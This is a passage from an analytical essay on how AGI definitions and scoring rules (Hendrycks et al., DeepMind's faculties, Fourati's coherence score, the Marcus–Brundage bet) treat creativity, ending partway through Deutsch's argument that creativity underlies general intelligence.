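The argument is much weaker if creativity is only partly missing. An ability that depends entirely on others can still fail when they work, because combining them is a task in itself. Suppose an original research project takes ten steps, from choosing a problem to judging the result, and a system gets each step right 90% of the time. If its errors are independent and it cannot go back to correct them, it will complete the project only about 35% of the time. It could do well on a separate test of each step and still fail to complete most projects. Burnell and colleagues accept this point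 for problem solving and social cognition, which they test separately even though both draw on simpler abilities. The same reasoning would support a separate test of creativity.

Studies of people also suggest that creativity and intelligence partly overlap. Gerwig and colleagues describe one study in which inhibition, the ability to hold back unwanted responses, predicted how original people's ideas were but did not predict their fluid intelligence. Someone with weak inhibition might reason well but, when asked for uses of a brick, settle for the first one that came to mind. In a brain-imaging study they also describe, the networks that predicted general intelligence and creative thinking shared 46% of their connections, a large but incomplete overlap.

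These abilities may be more separate in machines than in people. Hendrycks and colleagues found that AI models have excellent knowledge but almost no ability to form new memories, a combination that usually indicates brain damage in a person. Correlations between abilities in people are therefore a poor guide to how uneven an AI system can be. The argument about the closed bridge applies better to machines, because it depends on what the task requires of any system.

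### Moruzzi's survey

The philosopher Caterina Moruzzi (2020) argues in *Artificial Creativity and General Intelligence* that general intelligence requires creativity, but that creativity requires more than general intelligence. The paper draws on a September 2019 study at the University of Nottingham, in which 203 people completed an online questionnaire and two groups of ten took part in discussions. About two-thirds of the online respondents had an academic background, but they were not AI researchers giving an expert view of AGI. The questions were about AI and art, including whether AI would replace human artists within ten years.

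Many respondents doubted that AI could be creative because it lacked experience, flexibility and the ability to judge its own work. Moruzzi points out that AGI researchers were trying to build several of these, and concludes that progress towards creativity and towards AGI share some requirements. Respondents also mentioned feelings, personality and charisma, so Moruzzi infers that people might not consider even a system with general intelligence creative.

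Moruzzi describes the sample as small and unrepresentative, and acknowledges that a survey of non-experts may be the wrong kind of evidence for the first of these conclusions. The reasoning is also flawed, because creativity and general intelligence could share many requirements without either being necessary for the other, just as running and swimming both require healthy lungs but a good runner may be unable to swim. The survey is better evidence of what people mean by "creative", and some of them evidently mean something that no test of ability would measure.

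### Which failures could occur alone

A complete inability to have new ideas could not occur alone, since it would also ruin planning and reasoning about anything unfamiliar. It is harder to rule out that a severe shortage of everyday creativity could occur alone. The patients with amnesia had such a shortage alongside ordinary IQs, but they had also lost much of their memory. Nobody has shown that a person can be this short of creativity without another serious deficit.

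A system could easily give stock answers and have no other shortcoming. It would only have to settle for the obvious response, as many intelligent people do. Some of these people do better when asked for creative ideas, so a test should include that instruction before anyone concludes that a system lacks the ability.

A system could also be unable to do original work at a professional standard, or to change a field, without lacking other abilities. This is true of many people who reason and plan very well. A system might also lack only conscious intentions, but that would not necessarily lower any of its scores.

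The system in the question must therefore have some creativity. It could find a way round the closed bridge, but it might never write a novel worth publishing.

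## Where capability-profile definitions put creativity

A capability profile reveals a shortage of creativity only if at least one of the listed abilities depends on it. One hypothetical system produces many ideas quickly, but none are original. When asked for uses of a pencil, it lists 40 in a minute, from sketching to stirring paint, all of them common answers. Its stories have clear prose and stock plots. Telling it to be original makes no difference, so this is a lack of ability and not just a habit. In everything else, it does at least as well as a well-educated adult.

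Researchers have proposed several lists of the abilities AGI needs, and whether a fluent but unoriginal system qualifies depends on the list.

### Retrieval fluency in the Hendrycks framework

Hendrycks and colleagues test ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total: mathematics, general knowledge, reading and writing, speed, on-the-spot reasoning, visual processing, auditory processing, working memory, and the storage and retrieval of long-term memories, which count as two. They explain on their project page that they chose equal weights "to prioritize breadth". They accept that other weights could be reasonable.

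"A Definition of AGI" does not include creativity among its ten cognitive domains. The closest ability is retrieval fluency, which is part of long-term memory retrieval. It accounts for 6% of the total score, split equally among six items. A system earns credit for an item if it does at least as well as a typical well-educated adult, usually within 60 seconds.

| Kind of fluency | What the system must do quickly | Example |
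|---|---|---|
| Ideational | Produce ideas or words on a topic | List uses of a pencil |
| Expressional | Find different ways to express an idea | Describe a sunset so that it seems peaceful, dramatic or lonely |
| Alternative-solution | Think of several solutions to a practical problem | List ways to get a reluctant child to go to school |
| Word | Produce words that share a feature other than meaning | List words that rhyme with "tone" |
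| Naming | Call common objects by their names | Name the objects in a slideshow |
| Figural | Draw as many things as possible | Join dots into different designs, using four straight lines each |

Word fluency and naming leave no room for originality. "Bone" is as good a rhyme for "tone" as any other, and the right name for a chair is "chair". The drawing tasks require designs that differ from one another, which is much easier than drawing something nobody else would think of. Ideational, expressional and alternative-solution fluency do allow original answers, but common ones count too, such as a parent promising the reluctant child a treat or offering to walk there together.

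In a note on testing, Hendrycks and colleagues give "quantity and originality of responses" as an example of what to compare with human performance. But they don't explain how to score originality, and many of their sample tasks only require giving as many answers as possible.

Hendrycks and colleagues based their framework on CHC theory, which treats having many ideas and having original ones as separate abilities. *Gf*, a set of slides that defines the theory's narrow abilities, lists nine for producing words, ideas or drawings from memory. The entry for ideational fluency reads "Quantity not quality is emphasized", while a separate entry for originality covers "original, clever, or uncommon" responses. Hendrycks and colleagues test six of the nine and leave out three, including originality.

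This omission would matter less if fluency were a good sign of originality. Silvia, Beaty and Nusbaum (2013), in *Verbal fluency and creativity*, tested the connection on 131 people taking psychology courses. Older tests gave a point for each answer that nobody else gave. People who give more answers also tend to give more unusual ones, so originality was hard to separate from quantity. In one classic study of children, scores for the two correlated at 0.89. Silvia and colleagues instead asked for creative uses of a rope and a box, told participants that creativity mattered more than quantity, and had raters score each set of answers from 1 to 5. Participants also did 16 fluency tasks, such as listing synonyms for "hot".

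People who did better on the fluency tasks tended to have more creative ideas. Those one standard deviation above the mean in general retrieval ability averaged 0.44 standard deviations above the mean in rated creativity. Retrieval ability therefore accounts for about a fifth of the variation in rated creativity, so a fluency score is useful but limited evidence of a person's originality.

A high fluency score is probably weaker evidence of creativity in a machine than in a person. Silvia and colleagues point out that fluency tasks require people to switch to a new category when they get stuck and to resist the first answers that come to mind. Someone who runs out of ordinary uses for a pencil after half a minute needs those skills to keep going. A language model trained on thousands of such lists may never run out, so it can list more uses than an adult without producing an unusual one.

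GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) both got 4 of the 6 points for fluency, although GPT-5's overall score was more than twice as high (57% against 27%). Hendrycks and colleagues do not say which points each model earned, but naming and figural fluency require a system to see or draw pictures, and the GPT-4 they tested could do neither. Its 4 points therefore almost certainly came from the text tasks, which would mean that a 2023 model already matched educated adults at listing ideas.

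Some items elsewhere in the framework sound related to creativity, but their sample tasks require little of it. Hendrycks and colleagues treat visual generation, the ability to produce images and short videos, as a measurable stand-in for "imaginative synthesis". It is worth 3%, but the person writing the prompt does most of the imagining, for example by specifying a horse with eight legs, or Abraham Lincoln touching his toes while George Washington does chin-ups. Writing is also worth 3%, and a system earns all of it by scoring 4 out of 6 on essay questions from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. One sample task, an essay for or against making remote work the default for office jobs, needs a clear structure and sensible points but no new idea. The description of auditory processing includes working "creatively" with sound, but the music items involve tasks such as repeating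 a rhythm or picking the higher of two notes, and none involves composing.

A grader who only counted answers would therefore give the fluent but unoriginal system 100%, which would make it AGI. A stricter grader could require originality in the three items that allow it and give the system 97%, which would fall short of AGI. Both graders would be following the rules, since Hendrycks and colleagues describe their examples as illustrations and expect different people to make their own estimates. Even the stricter grader could only require as much originality as a typical educated adult can show in 60 seconds.

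### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues also list ten abilities, which they call faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking), and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. They discuss creativity separately, along with response speed and a system's propensities, as considerations beyond the ten faculties.

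They set creativity apart mainly because it is hard to measure. People disagree about what it is, and judgements of quality are subjective and vary from field to field, especially when a work has entirely new features. These are real difficulties, but they don't explain why creativity is off the list, because something at least as hard to measure is on it. The full list includes "thought generation", the ability to produce internal thoughts, which Burnell and colleagues acknowledge "may be difficult or impossible to evaluate".

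Creativity is easier to evaluate than that. Raters scored ideas for Silvia and colleagues, and they could score answers from a system and from the human sample without knowing which were which. In some fields, quality is hardly subjective. A mathematical proof is either valid or not, so judges would only have to decide how new it was.

Burnell and colleagues would instead test cognitive flexibility, world knowledge and problem solving, but a system could have all these components of creativity and still fail to combine them. Similarly, a pianist can pass separate tests of scales, sight-reading and harmony and still be unable to improvise.

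Researchers can measure how well cognitive faculties predict creativity by testing people on both. Silvia and colleagues cite two studies in which fluid intelligence predicted divergent thinking with coefficients of 0.45 and 0.51. Even the higher coefficient accounts for only about a quarter of the differences between people in divergent thinking. Several faculties together should predict it better, but Burnell and colleagues don't estimate how much better, and they acknowledge that researchers still need to establish how each faculty relates to real-world performance.

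Burnell and colleagues also describe the component abilities inconsistently. When they discuss creativity, they say that cognitive flexibility includes "the ability to generate a wide variety of distinct ideas", but its entry in their full list of abilities mentions only switching between tasks, concepts or ways of thinking. A tester working from that entry could use a card-sorting game, in which the player has to notice that the sorting rule has changed, and never ask for an idea. The separate ability they call generation doesn't cover producing ideas either, because they define it as skill in carrying out an output, as distinct from deciding what to produce. For written language, it includes correct grammar and well-chosen words.

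Two other entries do require new ideas. Abductive reasoning involves forming a new hypothesis that would explain a set of observations, and knowledge discovery is the ability to come up with new hypotheses, experiments and solutions in science. The list therefore covers scientific creativity much better than stories, jokes or music.

The fluent but unoriginal system would do well on world knowledge and on switching between tasks. It could even produce a wide variety of ideas, since fairly common ideas can be very different from each other, such as using a pencil as a bookmark or as a drumstick. It would also have little trouble with everyday abduction, such as explaining a wet pavement, because the best explanation is usually the familiar one.

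Knowledge discovery might not expose the problem, though it should. It is only one of five kinds of problem solving on the list, so if a tester averaged them, a system that scored 95 out of 100 on the other four and 5 on knowledge discovery would still get 77 for problem solving. The human sample also makes the test easier. Most adults who have finished upper secondary school have little practice in designing experiments, so suggestions from a textbook might be enough to beat the median person.

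The system could therefore score above the sample median on all ten faculties. Burnell and colleagues wouldn't rely on that profile alone, because they also recommend testing a system on the work it will do. A publisher who tested this system by having it write novels would soon notice that the plots were stock.

### *Levels of AGI*

Google DeepMind's earlier framework, *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), included creativity among the things a test of AGI should measure, along with language, mathematics, spatial reasoning, social intelligence and the ability to learn new skills. The paper also criticised OpenAI's focus on economic value, partly because the value of artistic creativity may be hard to define in economic terms.

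The 2023 group wanted the test to include open-ended tasks that people would have to judge. They suspected that these tasks would reflect real life better than conventional tests, although they would be harder to score. Three of the group, Meredith Ringel Morris, Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg, later co-wrote the 2026 framework, which gives much the same difficulty as a reason to set creativity apart. The 2023 group had an easier job because they described what a test should contain without building one, so they didn't have to decide how to score the open-ended tasks.

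A system's level depends on how it compares with people who have the relevant skill. "Competent" means at least as good as the median skilled adult, "Expert" and "Exceptional" start at the 90th and 99th percentiles, and "Superhuman" means better than everyone. For writing in English, the comparison group is adults who are literate and fluent in the language. Morris and colleagues don't specify the comparison group for creativity. Comparing a system with everyone who can make up a story sets a standard of everyday creativity, while comparing it with practised writers sets a standard closer to professional work. The same system could be Competent by one standard and far below that level by the other.

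The ratings that Morris and colleagues gave to existing systems suggest they were thinking of quality more than originality. They put DALL-E 2, an image generator, at the Expert level for producing images because its pictures were better than most people could draw. It fell short of the next level because it drew hands with the wrong number of fingers and produced illegible text.

Morris and colleagues' framework allows two answers for the fluent but unoriginal system. A Competent AGI has to be Competent on most cognitive tasks. They expect the required share to be very high but probably not 100%, since individual people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. A system that fails only when it needs an original idea might well qualify. But they also write that showing a system is not AGI at a given level "simply requires identifying tasks that people can typically do" and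 the system cannot. Most people can probably think of at least one slightly unusual use for a pencil if they try, so a system that cannot would fail by that rule.

The two statements are compatible if a single failure is only a reason for doubt, but then somebody has to decide how many failures are too many. Morris and colleagues leave open both that number and whether some tasks should be compulsory. They give metacognitive tasks, not creative ones, as an example of tasks that might be compulsory.

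### An older list that includes creation

*Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) comes closest to making creativity a requirement. It lists 14 areas of competence, developed around a 2009 workshop at the University of Tennessee. One is "Building/Creation", which includes forming new concepts and inventing things with words.

Adams and colleagues wrote that they would be reluctant to call a system human-level if it could not create new concepts when a situation called for them, even if it answered questions vastly better than Watson, the IBM program that had beaten two *Jeopardy!* champions a year before they published. This is a modest requirement. Their plan for developing AGI follows the way children develop, and they suggest testing systems in places such as a virtual or robot preschool with blocks and a role-play corner,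 so presumably a concept would only have to be new to the system, as a child's ideas are new to the child.

The list is weak evidence that AGI requires creativity. Adams and colleagues present it as a rough, intuitive guide for inventing test tasks, explicitly avoid endorsing any particular list, and attach no weights or pass marks. Their remark about new concepts is an intuition they don't argue for. The fluent but unoriginal system would do badly at inventing things with words, so they might hesitate to call it human-level. But it might still form a new concept when its work required one, such as a category for customers who pay late only in December, and then their stated objection would not apply.

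### Abilities that are not on the list

A total score like the one Hendrycks and colleagues use is a weighted sum:

total = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ,

where each a is the score for a listed ability and each w is its weight. If originality is not one of the a's, then a change in originality alone leaves the total exactly the same. Suppose a second system matches the fluent but unoriginal one on every listed ability but is as inventive as a good novelist. The two systems get the same total. Reporting the whole profile instead of the total doesn't help, because there is no row in which the difference could appear.

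The exception is a lack of creativity that also weakens listed abilities. For example, a complete inability to have new ideas would weaken on-the-spot reasoning. The fluent but unoriginal system can still solve unfamiliar problems, so its scores stay high.

Hendrycks and colleagues, perhaps without intending to, chose items that let a system score 100% without much creativity, so such a score wouldn't show that AGI doesn't need creativity. They acknowledge that their list is not exhaustive and give bodily skills as an example of what they deliberately excluded, but they don't discuss leaving out creativity. Burnell and colleagues do discuss it, and they call their own list a starting point.

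Adding a basic test of originality would be fairly easy. A tester could ask for the most original use of a pencil instead of the longest list of uses, and have raters compare the system's answers with those of educated adults. Making sure the answers were new to the system would be harder. Burnell and colleagues recommend keeping test questions private, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rewording them, so that a system can't repeat answers it has already seen. Neither precaution is enough for a pencil, because people have long published odd uses for pencils, and a model could repeat one the raters had never seen. The tester would need objects or situations that nobody has written about.

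## How much one missing ability lowers an AGI score

Suppose a tester adds creativity to the list of abilities, and a system then scores very low on it but gets full marks for everything else. Whether that system is AGI depends on the rule for turning a list of scores into a verdict. Three kinds of rule are common:

- A compensatory rule lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. A school that averages a pupil's marks uses one, so a pupil who fails art can still finish near the top of the class.
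- A conjunctive rule sets a minimum for every ability. A learner driver may have to pass both a theory test and a road test, and a perfect theory score doesn't excuse hitting a parked car.
- A count rule requires success at a set number of listed tasks, such as eight of ten, no matter which eight.

### From the average to the minimum

Some compensatory rules are more forgiving than others. A formula called the generalised mean covers the whole range, from the ordinary average to a rule under which only the weakest ability counts. For n abilities with scores s₁ to sₙ, it is

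M_p = ((1/n) Σ s_i^p)^(1/p).

The generalized mean raises each score to the power p, averages the results, and raises that average to the power 1/p. At p = 1, this gives the arithmetic mean. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. At p = 0, the formula is undefined because 1/p has no value, so mathematicians use the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of all n scores, which the formula approaches as p approaches 0. At p = −1, the result is the harmonic mean, which is n divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals. As p approaches minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

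A road trip illustrates the harmonic mean. Suppose someone drives ten stretches of 100 km each, nine at 100 km/h and one at 20 km/h. The slow stretch takes five hours and the others take an hour each, so the trip covers 1,000 km in 14 hours. The average speed is about 71 km/h, which is the harmonic mean of the ten speeds. Their arithmetic mean is 92 km/h, and a driver who planned around that figure would arrive about three hours late.

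The same numbers apply to a system with ten abilities, nine of them at 100%:

| The remaining ability | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity, at 20% | 92% | 85% | 71% | 20% |
| Creativity, at 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Memory retrieval with no fluency, at 40% | 94% | 91% | 87% | 40% |
| Memory retrieval with fluency but no originality, at 70% | 97% | 96% | 96% | 70% |

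In the two rows for memory retrieval, creativity counts only through retrieval fluency. Fluency is worth 6 of that ability's 10 points in the Hendrycks framework, so a system with no fluency gets 40%. The fluent but unoriginal system from the previous section loses at most 3 points and gets 70%. The choice between the three means hardly affects that system's overall score. The choice matters most when creativity is a separate ability scored at zero, because the arithmetic mean is still 90% while the other results are all zero.

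The score also depends on how many abilities are listed. If there were 20, with 19 at 100% and creativity at 20%, the arithmetic mean would rise to 96%, the geometric to 92% and the harmonic to 83%, while the minimum would stay at 20%. A tester using any of the three means could therefore raise an uncreative system's score just by splitting mathematics into algebra, geometry and so on.

A system that scores 92% on every task also has the same average as one that scores 100% on nine-tenths of its tasks and 20% on the rest. Majumdar's formula, described in the first section, separates the two if the pass mark is 90% and the tester tolerates failure on less than a tenth of tasks.

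### Why 99% is not enough for Hendrycks and colleagues

Hendrycks and colleagues give each of their ten abilities up to 10 points and reserve the label AGI for a total of 100%. A system must therefore earn every point, and superhuman mathematics can't make up for a gap elsewhere. So although they add up the points, their rule for the label is conjunctive in practice. The total shows only how far a system has to go. If they had set the pass mark at 90%, the rule would be compensatory, and a system with no creativity could pass even if creativity were one of the ten abilities.

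Under this framework, even a trivial gap disqualifies a system as AGI. One point of the score is for pointer fluency, and a sample task is to draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds. A system that did everything else perfectly but was slow with a mouse would score 99% and would not count as AGI. So if lacking an ability disqualifies a system, that is not evidence that the ability is central to intelligence.

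Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the total can mislead. A system could score 90% overall but 0% for storing new long-term memories, and they describe such a system as impaired by a form of "amnesia" that would severely limit what it could do. They recommend reporting the whole profile as well as the total. If creativity were one of the ten abilities, a system that lacked only creativity would also score 90%, even though its problem would be never suggesting anything new rather than forgetting what its user told it the day before.

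A rule that requires every ability can also exclude most people. Suppose half of all educated adults reach the required standard for each of ten abilities. If the abilities were unrelated, only one adult in 1,024 would reach all ten standards. If scores follow bell curves and every pair of abilities correlates at 0.5, one in 11 would. Hendrycks and colleagues accept something like this, since they say that a score of 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything tested, not just anyone with a degree.

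With low enough minimums, most people would pass a conjunctive rule. But the system in the first section's invented profile would still fail if the creativity minimum were the level that 90% of adults reach, because it does better than only 6% of them.

### A score that penalises imbalance

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to averaging because it lets excellent scores hide a complete failure. On this view, a general system needs "coherent sufficiency", which means consistently high competence in every essential ability. The proposed score uses the generalised mean, but instead of choosing one value of p, Fourati calculates M_p for all values from −1 to 1 and takes the average:

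coherence score = ½ ∫ M_p dp, from p = −1 to p = 1.

Fourati applied this measure to the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues gave two OpenAI models. GPT-4 averaged 27% but had a coherence score of 7%. GPT-5 averaged 58% (Hendrycks and colleagues report a total of 57%) but had a coherence score of 24%, mainly because it scored zero for storing long-term memories. A single zero makes the generalised mean zero whenever p is zero or negative, so about half of the range of p adds almost nothing to the coherence score.

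Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth to keep the formula from breaking down. GPT-5's geometric mean of 16% depends on that replacement. It would be 0% with a true zero and 8% with a replacement a thousand times smaller.

Fourati also calculates what would happen if GPT-5's score for memory storage rose from 0% to 30% and nothing else changed. The average would rise by only 3 points, but the coherence score would more than double, to about 55%.

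The coherence score would treat a lack of creativity in the same way. With nine abilities at 100%, it works out as follows:

| Creativity | Average | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | about 38% |
| 1% | 90.1% | about 56% |
| 20% | 92% | about 84% |

Raising a system's creativity score from 0% to 1% adds 18 points to its coherence score, although a system at 1% is still hopeless at creative work. This is a serious flaw for this purpose, because the measure is most sensitive near 0%, where creativity scores are least reliable. Those scores depend on human judges, and one generous judge could easily turn a 0% into a 1%.

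Fourati supports the measure by comparing it with results on hard reasoning tests. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, which is closer to the model's coherence score of 24% than to its average of 58%. GPT-4's coherence score of 7% is close to its 6% on a difficult collection of language tasks. These matches are weak evidence, because a percentage on one test has no fixed relation to a percentage on another. Results also vary so much between tests that it is easy to find one that matches almost any score. In the benchmark results that Fourati also analyses, GPT-5.1 scored 94% on one set of contest mathematics problems and 1% on a harder set.

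The human comparison matters because most adults would also score close to zero on the harder set of problems, so a geometric mean that included it would give them a very low overall score. The same would happen if a tester measured creativity by the ability to change a field of science.

Fourati's appendix applies the same reasoning within each ability. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 70% for on-the-spot reasoning, although it scored zero on one component, working out a hidden sorting rule from feedback. Using a weighted geometric mean of the components lowers that score to 19%. The same change would lower the memory retrieval score of a system with no retrieval fluency from 40% to almost zero. Treating creativity as part of a larger ability therefore reduces the effect of a gap only if the tester uses an arithmetic mean to combine that ability's components.

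Fourati doesn't recommend using the minimum score alone, because it changes only when the weakest ability improves. If a system scored 20% on creativity, raising its other nine abilities from 60% to 100% would leave its minimum at 20%. Fourati also says that no single number can fully capture general intelligence and recommends publishing the average and the coherence score together.

### An all-or-nothing test

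The strictest conjunctive rule comes from Matej Šprogar's *Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), which proposes twelve requirements, each with its own test. Under this rule, a system that fails any one test is not AGI, but passing all twelve does not prove that it is.

In the tests, a system receives a stream of signals, each a row of ten bits (zeros and ones) with no meaning that it could know in advance, and has to learn to predict the next row. The tests don't involve language or school subjects. Every copy of the system must start from the same untaught state. The system must also be deterministic, which means that the same history of signals always leaves it in the same state.

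Šprogar uses an all-or-nothing rule because specialised systems can meet any one of the twelve requirements. If a system could qualify by meeting only some of them, a narrow program might pass as general. Meeting all twelve at once is much harder. A builder could still design a system around the tests, which are public, so Šprogar treats a pass as meaningful only if the builders didn't know the tests. Šprogar knows of no such pass.

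This protects against calling a narrow system general, but it raises the risk of rejecting a general one, because a single wrong requirement is enough to rule it out. If each of the twelve requirements had an independent 90% chance of being necessary, the chance that all of them were necessary would be only 28%. Determinism could easily be a wrong requirement. Šprogar defends it by analogy with the brain, where neurons behave mostly predictably, but it's hard to see why a system couldn't be intelligent if chance affected its learning.

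These tests couldn't measure creativity directly, because a novel or a theory doesn't fit in a row of ten bits. But anyone who added creativity to an all-or-nothing list would face the same difficulty, because the rule assumes that every item on the list is necessary and can't show that creativity is. They would have to argue for that separately.

### Eight tasks out of ten

The best-known rule for judging AGI by the number of tasks it can do comes from a bet between Gary Marcus, a scientist and prominent sceptic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published on 30 December 2024, lists ten tasks. They agreed that a panel of judges would decide whether AI could do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if it can, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it can't.

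| Task | Needs a high level of creativity? |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its twists and jokes, and answer questions about it | No |
| Do the same for a new novel | No |
| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without making anything up | No |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | No |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | No |
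| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description | No |
| Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, both fiction and non-fiction | Yes |
| Write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar | Yes |
| Make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize | Yes |
| Translate published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check | No |

The right-hand column is a judgement, and some of the tasks marked "No" need a little creativity. A puzzle may take insight, and a lawyer sometimes wins with an argument nobody has tried before. But a system with everyday creativity and enough skill could do all seven.

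A system that failed only the three highly creative tasks would score seven out of ten, one below the pass mark of eight. More generally, if c of the n tasks depend on a missing ability and the pass mark is k, the system passes only if n − c is at least k. A system that could make great discoveries but not write great books or films would score eight and pass, so the test excludes systems that generally lack high-level creativity but not those that lack only literary talent.

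The result depends on how many creative tasks are on the list. Marcus and Brundage took the tasks from two of Marcus's earlier lists and left out physical ones, such as cooking a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen, partly because they didn't want the bet to depend on advances in hardware. If they had included the meal instead of the screenplay, a system with no high-level creativity but a capable robot body could have passed by completing eight tasks. Under a count rule, failures are counted separately even when they have the same cause, so a lack of creativity counts as three failures on this list.

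The three tasks also require far more creativity than most people have. The *Fortune* article *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) presents the list as a way to make the "well-educated adult" standard tangible, and gives an Oscar-calibre screenplay as something such an adult can write, though hardly any can. Marcus and Brundage say that only four of the tasks can be expected of ordinary adults, while two require an expert and four "push to the limits of the most proficient humans". A typical adult would therefore score about four out of ten.

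One reader objected in a comment on the original announcement that the books, the screenplay and the discovery go well beyond AGI and come close to superintelligence. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, published by the consulting firm Forrester in September 2026, makes a similar objection to several of the ten tasks.

That objection is right about the tasks, but Marcus and Brundage made a narrower claim than their critics suggest. They agreed that success at eight tasks would be "strong evidence" that a system was general, but they did not say that a system that succeeded at fewer could not be general. If a system scored seven because it lacked high-level creativity, Brundage would lose the bet, but the system could still be AGI.

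Even so, people now use the list as a general test of AGI. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that Marcus cited it in reply to Huang's announcement in September 2026, and includes it among the tests for GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model that prompted the announcement. *On Progress Toward AGI*, an online forum discussion, quotes a post Marcus wrote when Astra came out, in which he said that no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks as far as he knew. Within days, OpenAI announced that a more capable internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and that Astra had formalised and verified the proof. The last task requires this kind of work, but one proof is not enough to pass it. The judges will use 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, and a system has to get all 20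 right, so this count rule contains a conjunctive rule.

### Whether creativity is a bottleneck

None of these rules is correct in itself. Which one suits a set of abilities depends on how real work combines them.

A system with nine perfect abilities and no creativity would succeed at 90% of jobs if each job needed exactly one ability and all ten were needed equally often. That equals the arithmetic mean of its ability scores. If each job needed three abilities drawn at random from the ten, 30% of jobs would need creativity, and the system would succeed at only 70%. If each job needed all ten, it would succeed at none, and the minimum of its ability scores would be the right overall score. The case for a strict rule therefore depends on the claim that most jobs need the missing ability together with others, so that a system without it would fail the whole job.

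Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest components ultimately limit its performance. The comparison is fair for parts that everything else depends on, such as a car's fuel pump, but not for parts like the radio, which the car can run without. Long-term memory is more like the fuel pump, because almost any job that lasts more than a day requires the system to remember what it has already done.

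A lack of creativity limits a system in some jobs and doesn't matter in others, so neither the average nor the minimum score describes its effect well. A bookkeeper or a translator of appliance manuals can work for months without needing an original idea, beyond the everyday problem-solving that the system can already do. But for a research scientist, a lack of original ideas can ruin every project, even if the experiments and statistics are sound. Hendrycks and colleagues give examples of abilities that work together, such as reasoning and mathematical knowledge in advanced mathematics, or sight, hearing and working memory in watching a film, but none of their examples involves producing original ideas.

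Fourati's main evidence for a strict rule comes from people. Those who do well at one broad ability tend to do well at others, and limits on working memory or processing speed can hold back reasoning. But a correlation between abilities doesn't show that a weakness in one limits the rest, and the findings about working memory and speed are weak evidence about creativity. If a lack of creativity did weaken a system's other abilities, their scores would already be lower. If a system has full marks for the other nine, lowering its score because abilities usually depend on each other would penalise it for a problem it evidently doesn't have. A strict rule would still make sense for jobs that need several abilities at once.

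A workaround can also keep a weakness from becoming a bottleneck. AI developers make up for a model's poor long-term memory by giving it a huge amount of text at the start of each task, and they make up for unreliable recall by letting it search for facts. Hendrycks and colleagues call such methods "capability contortions" and warn that they hide weaknesses without removing them. For example, rereading everything takes a lot of computation and stops working when a job involves weeks of accumulated context.

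An unoriginal system might compensate by producing and testing thousands of slight variations on familiar ideas. That could work well for computer code, where tests quickly show whether a program runs, but badly for novels, which somebody has to read. A person could instead supply the ideas, but Marcus and Brundage rule that out for their three creative tasks, which a system has to do "with little or no human involvement".

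That last workaround suggests a way to measure how much the gap matters without choosing a value of p. A tester could give the system a representative set of complete jobs, then repeat them with a person who supplies original ideas when needed but does nothing else. If 3% of the jobs went from failure to success, creativity would be a minor gap for that kind of work. If 60% did, it would be a bottleneck, and an average score of 90% would be badly misleading.

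## The case for requiring creativity, and the Einstein test

A scoring rule can require creativity without justifying the requirement. The physicist David Deutsch and Demis Hassabis both think creativity should be required for AGI. Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that language models lack the kind of creativity that great scientific discoveries require. Hassabis has also proposed the Einstein test, in which researchers train an AI only on knowledge from before a great discovery and see whether it makes that discovery.

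### Deutsch on explanations

Deutsch set out his argument in "Creative Blocks", a 2012 essay for the magazine *Aeon*. He doesn't treat creativity as one ability among many. He thinks it is what makes a mind general in the first place, for roughly these reasons:

1. People are general because they can deal with problems that nobody prepared them for.
2. Dealing with such a problem takes an explanation, an account of what is happening and why, and sometimes nobody has thought of the right one yet.
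3. Explanations do not follow from data. Someone has to guess one and then look for faults in it.
4. A system that cannot create new explanations is therefore stuck with the ones its builders gave it. It may be good at a long list of tasks, but it is not general.

Deutsch takes the third step from the philosopher Karl Popper and illustrates it with calendar years. Until the end of 1999, every year he had lived through began with "19". A system that only extended patterns would have predicted another "19" on 1 January 2000, but Deutsch expected "20" because he knew how people number years.

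On this view, all of a general mind's abilities depend on the same ability, which is creating explanations. If Deutsch is right, a system with full marks for everything except creativity must have earned them in some other way, perhaps by drawing on its builders' knowledge.

But the second premise requires very little creativity. A driver whose car won't start might guess that the battery is flat because a door was open all night. That explanation only has to be new to the driver. A system that matches people at reasoning and planning can already make guesses like this, so it meets Deutsch's requirement even if it never has an idea worth publishing. The argument excludes a system with no new ideas at all, but ordinary tests of reasoning exclude such a system too.

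Deutsch answers this in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, where he describes people as universal explainers. Just as a universal computer can run any program, a mind that can create explanations at all can, in principle, create any explanation that anyone could understand. If he is right, any mind that can explain a flat battery could, in principle, also explain gravity.

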